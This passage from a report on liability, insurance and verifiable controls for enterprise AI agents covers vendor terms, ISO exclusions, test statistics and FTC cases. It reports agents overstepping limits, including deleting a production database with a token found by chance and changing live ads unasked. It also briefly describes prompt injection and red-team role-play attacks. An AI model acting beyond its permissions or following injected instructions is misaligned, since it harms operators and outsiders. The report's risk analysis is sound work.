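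The phrase is fairly ordinary. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also made customers "solely responsible" for all use of the model's output. Meta's clause is more troubling because it covers features that Meta switches on itself. The earlier wording made advertisers responsible when they chose to use Meta's AI tools, according to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026). Advertising agencies have since complained that the tools added links, translated text and generated images in live advertisements without being asked, and at least one agency took down live advertisements to remove the changes.

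An advertiser can switch these tools off campaign by campaign, but only if it notices that they are on. Meta knows in advance which features it will activate. It is hard to justify making the advertiser bear the whole risk of a change it neither requested nor saw. The advertiser also can't easily refuse the terms, because Meta treats continued business use of its products as acceptance.

Meta's separate Business AI Terms for agents that talk to customers require the business to indemnify Meta against claims arising from the agent's use. National Law Review gives the example of an agent on WhatsApp that misstates a refund policy. The business could face a claim from the shopper and have to pay for Meta's legal defence. Whether a court would enforce the indemnity depends on the claim and the applicable law, but National Law Review sensibly advises businesses to plan as though it would.

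Meta offers better terms to paying users of its Llama API, an interface for building on its models. It indemnifies them against intellectual-property claims, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta indemnifies Paid Services users for IP claims*. The retailer would therefore have to check the terms of each Meta product it uses, because cover varies between products.

### Anthropic, xAI and the duty to report

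Under Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025, the company and its customers also give each other intellectual-property indemnities, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access without being liable for the suspension. If a suspension stopped the refund agent during the Christmas returns period, the retailer would probably have to pay for extra clerks itself.

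Under a customer agreement from xAI, the lab that makes Grok, a vendor that builds xAI's models into its own products is responsible to xAI for each of its end users. Those users have no direct contract with xAI, so a retailer that bought such a product would have to bring any contract claim against the vendor, even if the fault lay in xAI's model. The vendor could then pursue xAI, subject to whatever liability cap it had accepted.

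These contracts deal more with money than with warnings. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required customers to promptly report any unauthorised access to their accounts. That helps OpenAI respond to stolen keys, but an agent that corrupts a stranger's database may have been fully authorised to use the customer's account, in which case this duty would not apply. The retailer would benefit more from a contract that required its vendor to report newly discovered weaknesses within a fixed number of days.

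A retailer with enough bargaining power could ask for that duty, a higher cap and an indemnity for outsiders' claims caused by the vendor's faults. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) recommends that contracts also set out what the AI is for, what the supplier warrants and when a person must review the AI's output. But a review clause can work against the retailer. If the retailer promised that a clerk would check every refund and later dropped the checks to save money, the vendor could blame the loss on the retailer's breach.

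Terms of service may not settle who bears a loss, even between a company and its own customers. A senior New York enforcement attorney warned in November that an AI agent's terms might not fully protect its makers if the agent mishandled users' money (Hill, 2026, *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*). Consumers might bring product liability claims. This is one official's warning, not a ruling, but a lab would be unwise to treat its terms as a complete defence.

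### What the new insurance exclusions remove

Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which covers claims that the business injured someone, damaged their property or committed certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Many US insurers base these policies on standard wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI (AI that produces content such as text, images or code) took effect.

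| Form | Policy it modifies | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

The last form modifies a separate policy for harm caused by a business's products or finished work, so it matters more to a company that sells machines containing AI than to a shop that uses an agent for refunds.

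Insurers don't have to adopt these ISO forms. They can add one to only some customers' policies, write their own exclusion, or leave their policies unchanged. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for management and professional liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. The retailer therefore has to read its own policy to find out whether it has cover, and read it again at each renewal.

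If the purchasing agent published a false complaint about a supplier and the supplier sued for defamation, either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could remove cover for the claim. If the retailer also let an agent control warehouse equipment and a visitor was hurt, only CG 40 47 of the two could remove cover for the injury.

The words "arising out of" are likely to cause disputes because US courts often read them broadly. If a clerk checked the complaint and posted it herself, the insurer could still argue that the harm arose out of the AI that drafted it. The retailer would reply that the clerk's decision caused the harm.

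The exclusions may make no difference in the case of the corrupted database, because standard general liability wording doesn't count electronic data as tangible property. The policy might not have paid even before 2026. The same is true of much of the damage agents have caused so far, which has mostly involved data and accounts. For a retailer worried about that kind of damage, its cyber policy matters more.

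### What cyber and specialist policies cover

A typical cyber policy pays for investigating a break-in, restoring data, notifying the people affected and defending claims that follow. It may also replace income lost while systems are down. Insurers designed these policies mainly for attacks on the customer's own systems, but an agent can cause a loss without an attack.

If a stranger hid instructions in a refund request and the agent sent out customers' data, the retailer would have a good argument that its security had failed. That argument is harder to make in the PocketOS case, where the agent deleted the database with a working token and nobody had broken in. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, and the company might recover the cost of restoring its data under one of those, but probably not under a policy that requires a malicious act.

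Coverage for harm to outsiders is even less certain. A policy may cover claims that the retailer spread malicious software, but not claims that its agent made too many requests or changed a stranger's records. Vendors and labs often buy a different product, technology errors and omissions insurance, for claims that their services failed. It suits customers' claims better than claims by strangers who never received the service.

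Specialist AI insurance is meant to fill some of these gaps. The reinsurer Munich Re sells cover for AI that performs worse than an agreed standard, and Armilla arranges policies for AI failures with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Performance cover could help a retailer whose refund agent became much less accurate after a model update. But an agent can meet its accuracy target on refunds and still damage somebody's website, so the retailer would need separate policy wording to cover claims by outsiders.

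### Whether insurers will enforce good controls

An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. It can charge less for safer agents, and refuse to cover a company that gives an agent access to every system. After heavy losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, many cyber insurers began to require a second login step besides a password. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company is trying something similar for agents by linking insurance to audits against AIUC-1, a standard it helped create.

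Insurers can require some basic controls without much claims data. For example, a backup the agent can't delete is clearly safer than one it can. The insurer can check this control fairly easily by asking the retailer to show that an attempt to delete the backup with the agent's credential fails. The retailer has a strong reason to answer honestly, since an insurer may refuse to pay if the application contained a false statement.

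Setting the price is much harder. Suppose an insurer has covered 1,000 companies for a year and none of their agents has caused a $10 million loss. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the insurer can conclude only that each company's chance of such a loss is below about 0.3 percent a year. At 0.3 percent, the expected loss is $30,000 per company, so the fair annual price could be anywhere from almost nothing to $30,000, before costs and profit.

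To give a discount for a particular control, the insurer would also need to know how much that control reduces losses, which takes far more data. Incident lists such as Cyera's don't supply it, because they don't show how many agents ran without causing damage. The data also goes out of date when companies replace an agent's model, which they may do several times in a policy year.

Many companies may also suffer a loss at once, which makes the risk harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $130 million. Suppose instead that all 10,000 companies run agents on the same model, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance that a flaw in the model causes every company a $1 million loss. The average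 is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the flaw causes harm.

Real risks fall between these cases, since companies use different models and limit their agents in different ways. Insurers can ask which model each customer uses and restrict how much cover they sell to users of any one model. They can also set low limits or exclude AI altogether, which is the easiest response for an insurer that doesn't know how large the shared risk is.

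Excluding AI from policies weakens the pressure that insurers were expected to put on companies to control their agents. An insurer that doesn't cover the retailer's agent saves no money by inspecting it, and has no premium for that risk to reduce if the retailer improves the agent. The retailer still has a reason to be careful because it bears the loss itself, at least if it has enough assets to pay.

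Even an insurer that covers agents has reason to care mainly about losses that lead to claims. If the owner of the address-lookup website never discovers whose agent corrupted her database, the retailer's insurer pays nothing. The insurer would have little financial reason to require agents to identify themselves to the sites they visit, although this would help her more than most other controls.

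## Which claims of control an enterprise can support

When the retailer applies for insurance, signs a contract with a large customer or answers a regulator, it has to describe how it controls its agents. "The payment system rejects refunds above $200 per order from the refund agent's account" is a much better claim than "Our AI agents are under control", which is too vague to check. An insurer could test the first claim by asking the retailer to attempt a $201 refund through that account.

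### Five questions about any claim

A claim of control should answer five questions:

- Which agents does it cover?
- Which actions does it cover?
- What enforces the limit?
- What evidence is there that the limit works?
- Does it hold when the agent acts outside the organisational boundary?

The refund cap does well on the first four. It covers one agent and one action, the payment system enforces it, and a record of rejected test refunds is good evidence that it works. Its reach outside the boundary is limited. No outsider can get the agent to refund more than $200 on an order, but the cap doesn't restrict what the agent writes. If the agent promised a customer $500 by email, the payment system would block the payment, but the retailer might still owe the money, as Air Canada did after its chatbot's mistake.

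Companies often neglect to define which actions an agent may take. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,100 IT and security decision-makers named their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio thinks companies postpone this definition until they understand the agent better and rarely come back to it.

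An enterprise can start more easily with individual actions than with the whole agent. In *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026), Amit Verma of the software company Neuron7.ai suggests that some actions can run directly, some need confirmation and some should never be available to the model. Each decision gives the company a claim that somebody can check.

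### Eight claims, from checkable to unsupportable

The first claim in the table is easy to check, and no enterprise can support the last claim. The figures and dates in the last column are invented.

| Claim | What enforces it | How to check it | Wording the evidence could bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This agent has no credential for the payroll system" | The payroll system's login | Try the agent's credential; search for payroll keys the agent could read | "Payroll rejected the refund agent's credential on 2 November, and we found no payroll keys where that agent can read" |
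| "We can stop any of our agents within a minute" | The agent platform and the systems that issue credentials | Hold an unannounced drill | "In October's drill we stopped each of our 14 registered agents and cancelled its credentials within 50 seconds; jobs already sent to other companies continued" |
| "We can undo anything an agent does" | Backups the agent can't delete | Restore one | "We restored the order database in four hours on 9 October; we may be unable to recover payments or recall messages" |
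| "A person approves every important action" | The payment system, if it holds the payment | Plant false requests among the real ones | "The payment system holds refunds above $100 until a clerk approves them; clerks caught 46 of the 50 false ones we planted" |
| "We know about every agent we run" | Systems that refuse unregistered keys | Compare the registry with network traffic and staff laptops | "Our payment system refuses unregistered keys; our last scan found three agents using staff logins and may have missed others" |
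| "We can see everything our agents do" | Nothing, because logs record actions without limiting them | Reconstruct one agent's work from the previous day | "We can list every tool call the refund agent made in the past 90 days, but not what other companies' systems did as a result" |
| "Our agents resist prompt injection" | Mostly the model's training | Hire people to attack the agent | "Testers got the refund agent to propose a forbidden payment in 12 of 400 attempts; the payment system blocked all 12" |
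| "Our agents cannot harm third parties" | Nothing that covers every outside system | No test could cover every outsider | "Our agents send any outside site at most one request a second and sign each request; site owners can report problems to a published address" |

The payroll claim is narrow, and one system enforces it. The search for stray keys still matters because an agent may find one that nobody meant to give it, as the PocketOS agent did, by one account.

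The retailer should claim that it can stop any registered agent, not "any" agent, because a drill can cover only the agents it knows about. The drill should also check that staff can stop one agent without stopping the rest, since staff who can only shut down everything will probably hesitate. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells the ability to stop individual agents, compares a general shutdown to closing an assembly plant because one machine has a fault.

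A fast stop also does little good if nobody notices the problem. In a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix, respondents said they took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). Those times cover incidents caused by employees as well as by agents. A refund agent issuing 20 refunds an hour would issue 140 in seven hours, and stopping it within a minute of the order would not undo them. The retailer should therefore measure the time to stop the agent from its first bad action as well as from the order to stop.

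The retailer cannot support the claim about third parties, however it is worded, because the harm depends on systems the retailer has never seen. One request a second is trivial for a large shop's website but might be a nuisance on a very old server. The replacement describes only what the retailer's own systems will do. A website owner gets less reassurance from it, but she learns how to recognise the agent and where to complain.

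### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the retailer gives its refund agent 3,000 test requests and the agent handles all of them correctly. This is good evidence that failures are uncommon, but it doesn't show that the agent never fails.

If the agent's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

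(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

An agent that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass the whole test about one time in 20. A busy agent might carry out 10,000 actions in a day, and the result still allows ten failures among them. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 failures in 1,000. The retailer would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure in a million.

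Whether a 0.1 percent failure rate is acceptable depends on how much damage each failure can do. Ten wrong refunds on ten orders would cost at most $2,000 with the $200 cap in place, whereas ten deletions of the live order database would be intolerable. The retailer can accept fairly weak evidence about the model if an enforced limit keeps the damage from each mistake small.

The limit itself needs far fewer tests. The payment system applies the same rule every time, so a few well-chosen cases would reveal most faults. The retailer could try a refund of exactly $200, one of $201, and several small refunds that together exceed the cap on one order. It should repeat these tests whenever somebody changes the payment system.

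The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's real work. If the retailer wrote only 30 different emails and used each one 100 times, the results could be little more informative than 30 clean trials, for which the upper bound is about 10 percent.

If the lab or vendor replaces the model, the result supports even less, because the 3,000 trials tested an agent the retailer no longer uses. The new model may well be better on average, but it could fail on requests the old one handled correctly. The retailer needs to test again, and it can do that promptly only if the vendor announces the change.

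New websites cause a similar problem for the purchasing agent. Tests on 50 suppliers' sites support a conclusion only about sites like those 50. The next site may present prices in an unfamiliar way, and the statistical bound doesn't cover that case.

Adversaries weaken the result most, because they don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one unusual phrase makes the agent approve any refund, and the phrase appears in one in a million ordinary requests. A random test would almost certainly miss it. A criminal who discovered the phrase would put it in every request, and the agent would fail on all of them.

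Deliberate attacks on agents can succeed very often. Scale AI, which tests agents for other companies, employs "red teamers", who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They use role play and invented settings, and imitate the model's reasoning so that it mistakes their text for its own. In one project for a professional services firm, they got the agents to break their rules in 68 percent of cases during a task with several exchanges, IT Brew reports. This is a single result from a company that sells such tests, and the article doesn't specify whether other software would have blocked the resulting actions. It still suggests that an enterprise can't rely on a low failure rate on ordinary requests as evidence that its agents will resist an attacker.

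### What to demand from vendors and what to keep

The retailer can't run all these tests itself, so it needs evidence from its suppliers. CoSAI's framework calls for verifiable evidence behind every responsibility it assigns, and sorts that evidence into five categories:

- governance records, such as policies and approvals
- technical documents, such as configurations
- operational records, such as logs
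- assessments, such as attack tests and audits
- attestations, in which an outside party confirms compliance

A policy establishes only that somebody decided on a limit. To show that the limit works, the retailer also needs logs or test results.

CoSAI gives an example of the minimum a customer should require from each type of vendor. The last column adds requests that would help the retailer support its own claims.

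| Vendor | CoSAI's minimum | What the retailer should also request |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Model card; training-data documents; bias evaluations; red-team results; list of software components | The model version behind each result, and notice before it changes |
| Cloud or platform provider | SOC 2 Type II report; summary of attack tests; service commitments for incidents | Confirmation that the report covers the service running the agent |
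| Agentic provider | Documents on the agent's behaviour and on how people can override it; SOC 2 Type II report | A demonstration that an override also cancels credentials |
| Seller of finished AI software | Everything above that applies to its product | A log of what the built-in agent did in the retailer's account |

A model card summarises a model's intended uses, limitations and test results. A SOC 2 Type II report is an auditor's assessment of how a service company's controls worked over a period of time. The report can be good evidence that a vendor restricts its employees' access to customer data. However, the auditor probably didn't examine the agent's decisions, so a vendor with an excellent report could still supply an agent that pays the wrong person.

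The retailer has to keep evidence too. CoSAI's list for the enterprise includes its AI policy, risk register, training records and audit reports. The other requirements grow as the agent becomes more autonomous. If a clerk approves each refund, the retailer should collect evidence that the approval step works and test the override every quarter. If the clerk handles only exceptions, the retailer needs a regularly reviewed list of permissions, complete action logs and tests of its escalation procedures. It also has to test the stop control "monthly or after each deployment".

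It would be wiser to test the stop control both monthly and after each of the company's own deployments. With only monthly tests, a company could run a new version for weeks before discovering that the stop control no longer worked. If it tested only after its own deployments, it could miss a fault introduced by another company's update.

CoSAI also lists what an agent's logs should contain, including tool calls with their parameters, messages between agents, human overrides and attempts to cross a boundary. Records of boundary attempts are especially useful because they show whether an enforced limit has ever been triggered. But an empty list could mean either that the agent behaved well or that the logging failed. The retailer can tell which by planting a forbidden request and checking whether it appears in the log.

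Some of the framework's example targets are harder to meet than they look. One is to halt an agent ten seconds after a safety violation, on an incident commander's authority. A company that claims to do this almost certainly needs software that stops the agent automatically, under rules the commander approved beforehand.

### Stated confidence and narrower abilities

Surveys suggest that many companies claim more than they can support. WanAware, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, found that nine in ten IT leaders said they could root out rogue agents, but only 26 percent thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. Both answers can be true, because the retailer might find a faulty refund agent quickly and then spend days working out which customers it had underpaid. But a customer who hears that a company can find rogue agents may assume it also knows what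 they did.

Both of WanAware's figures are self-assessments, and IT Brew's account of the survey doesn't give the sample size or method. The high figure fits poorly with Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, in which fewer than half of security chiefs were confident they could identify all their agents. Okta sells identity software, so it benefits from a low figure. The difference may also come from the questions, because a company can be good at finding agents that misbehave without having a complete list of its agents.

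In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, 84 percent claimed they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Agents are harder still to follow when they work across several systems. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a Salt Security survey of more than 380 professionals, in which 12.5 percent could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome and 17.5 percent could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly.

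The research firm EMA found a more direct conflict in a survey for the security vendor Cequence. TechInformed reports that 94 percent of respondents were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 percent said new agents received just the access required for their task. At least 61 percent of respondents were therefore confident but did not report this practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that seven organisations, or 3.5 percent, said they most often first learned of an agent's out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner.

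Recovery plans have a similar weakness, because a target for recovery time doesn't show that an organisation can meet it until somebody has restored the data in that time. A survey of more than 800 business decision-makers, supported by the data-recovery company Rubrik, found that 95 percent of organisations had such targets. However, Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports that only 30 percent had robust, fully tested ways to reverse an agent's work.

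Clear rules do not guarantee good results either. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 professionals, 65 percent had experienced at least one agent incident in the past year, and 66 percent had clear guardrails defining agents' boundaries. At least 31 percent must therefore have had both, although some may have written their guardrails after the incident. The Paypers reports that the vendor Token Security commissioned the survey.

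*Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* (Daher, Fersht and Biswas, 2026) reports a larger survey, with more cautious questions about readiness, of 505 decision-makers at large companies for HFS Research and Infosys. Only 16 percent said their security infrastructure could readily handle threats specific to agents. Another 32 percent thought they could extend their existing frameworks, 29 percent had some measures they could adapt, and 23 percent needed significant upgrades.

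The report claims that more than half of companies acknowledged needing a major redesign, but its chart supports only the 23 percent figure. Infosys sells AI and consulting services that a company planning such a redesign might buy. HFS Research (2025) had already presented the 16 percent result from a sample of the same size, so the survey answers predate the break-ins of 2026.

Most of these sponsors sell a remedy for the weakness they found. Cequence's co-founder, for example, calls the respondents' confidence "a trap" and says his company's product was built to close the blind spot, according to Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. Strict questions about "every" action or a response "within minutes" will also get fewer positive answers than general ones, regardless of the sponsor's interests. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how many companies can control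 their agents, but they are better evidence that general confidence is a poor guide to any particular ability. None of these surveys tested respondents with a drill, which would measure that ability much better.

### When exaggerated claims become deceptive

In the United States, the FTC may take action against a company that exaggerates to consumers how well it controls its AI agents. The agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do, but it still pursues false statements about their capabilities, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In January it resolved a case against Growth Cave, which DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) treats as part of the agency's continuing work on deceptive AI marketing.

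The cases so far mostly concern other kinds of claim. The FTC's list includes settlements with Evolv Technologies, over allegedly false claims about its AI security-screening system, and with IntelliVision, over claims that its facial recognition was free of gender and racial bias. Evolv is probably the closer comparison for an enterprise that advertises safe agents, because its customers also relied on a promise of protection.

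The FTC's case against Workado shows the risk of advertising a figure without adequate tests to support it. The company advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC put the figure at 53 percent. Benesch reports that Workado avoided a financial penalty, although the proposed order required it to stop marketing the product's accuracy, notify customers and accept compliance monitoring. A retailer that advertised its refund agent as "99.9 percent safe" after 3,000 tests would take a similar risk if the tests covered only ordinary requests and the advertisement implied protection from attackers.

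The penalties can be small in practice. Air AI allegedly misled small businesses about earnings and refunds. It agreed to an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay. CFO Dive reports that the operators will pay $50,000 and that the settlement bans them from selling business opportunities. For a solvent retailer, losing an insurance payout over a false statement in its application could cost far more.

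This kind of enforcement also gives companies a reason to say little. A regulator can check "we stop every registered agent within a minute" against the results of a drill, but it would struggle to disprove "we take AI safety seriously". A company that fears a deception case may prefer not to volunteer a precise claim or the evidence behind it, so customers and insurers have to ask for both.
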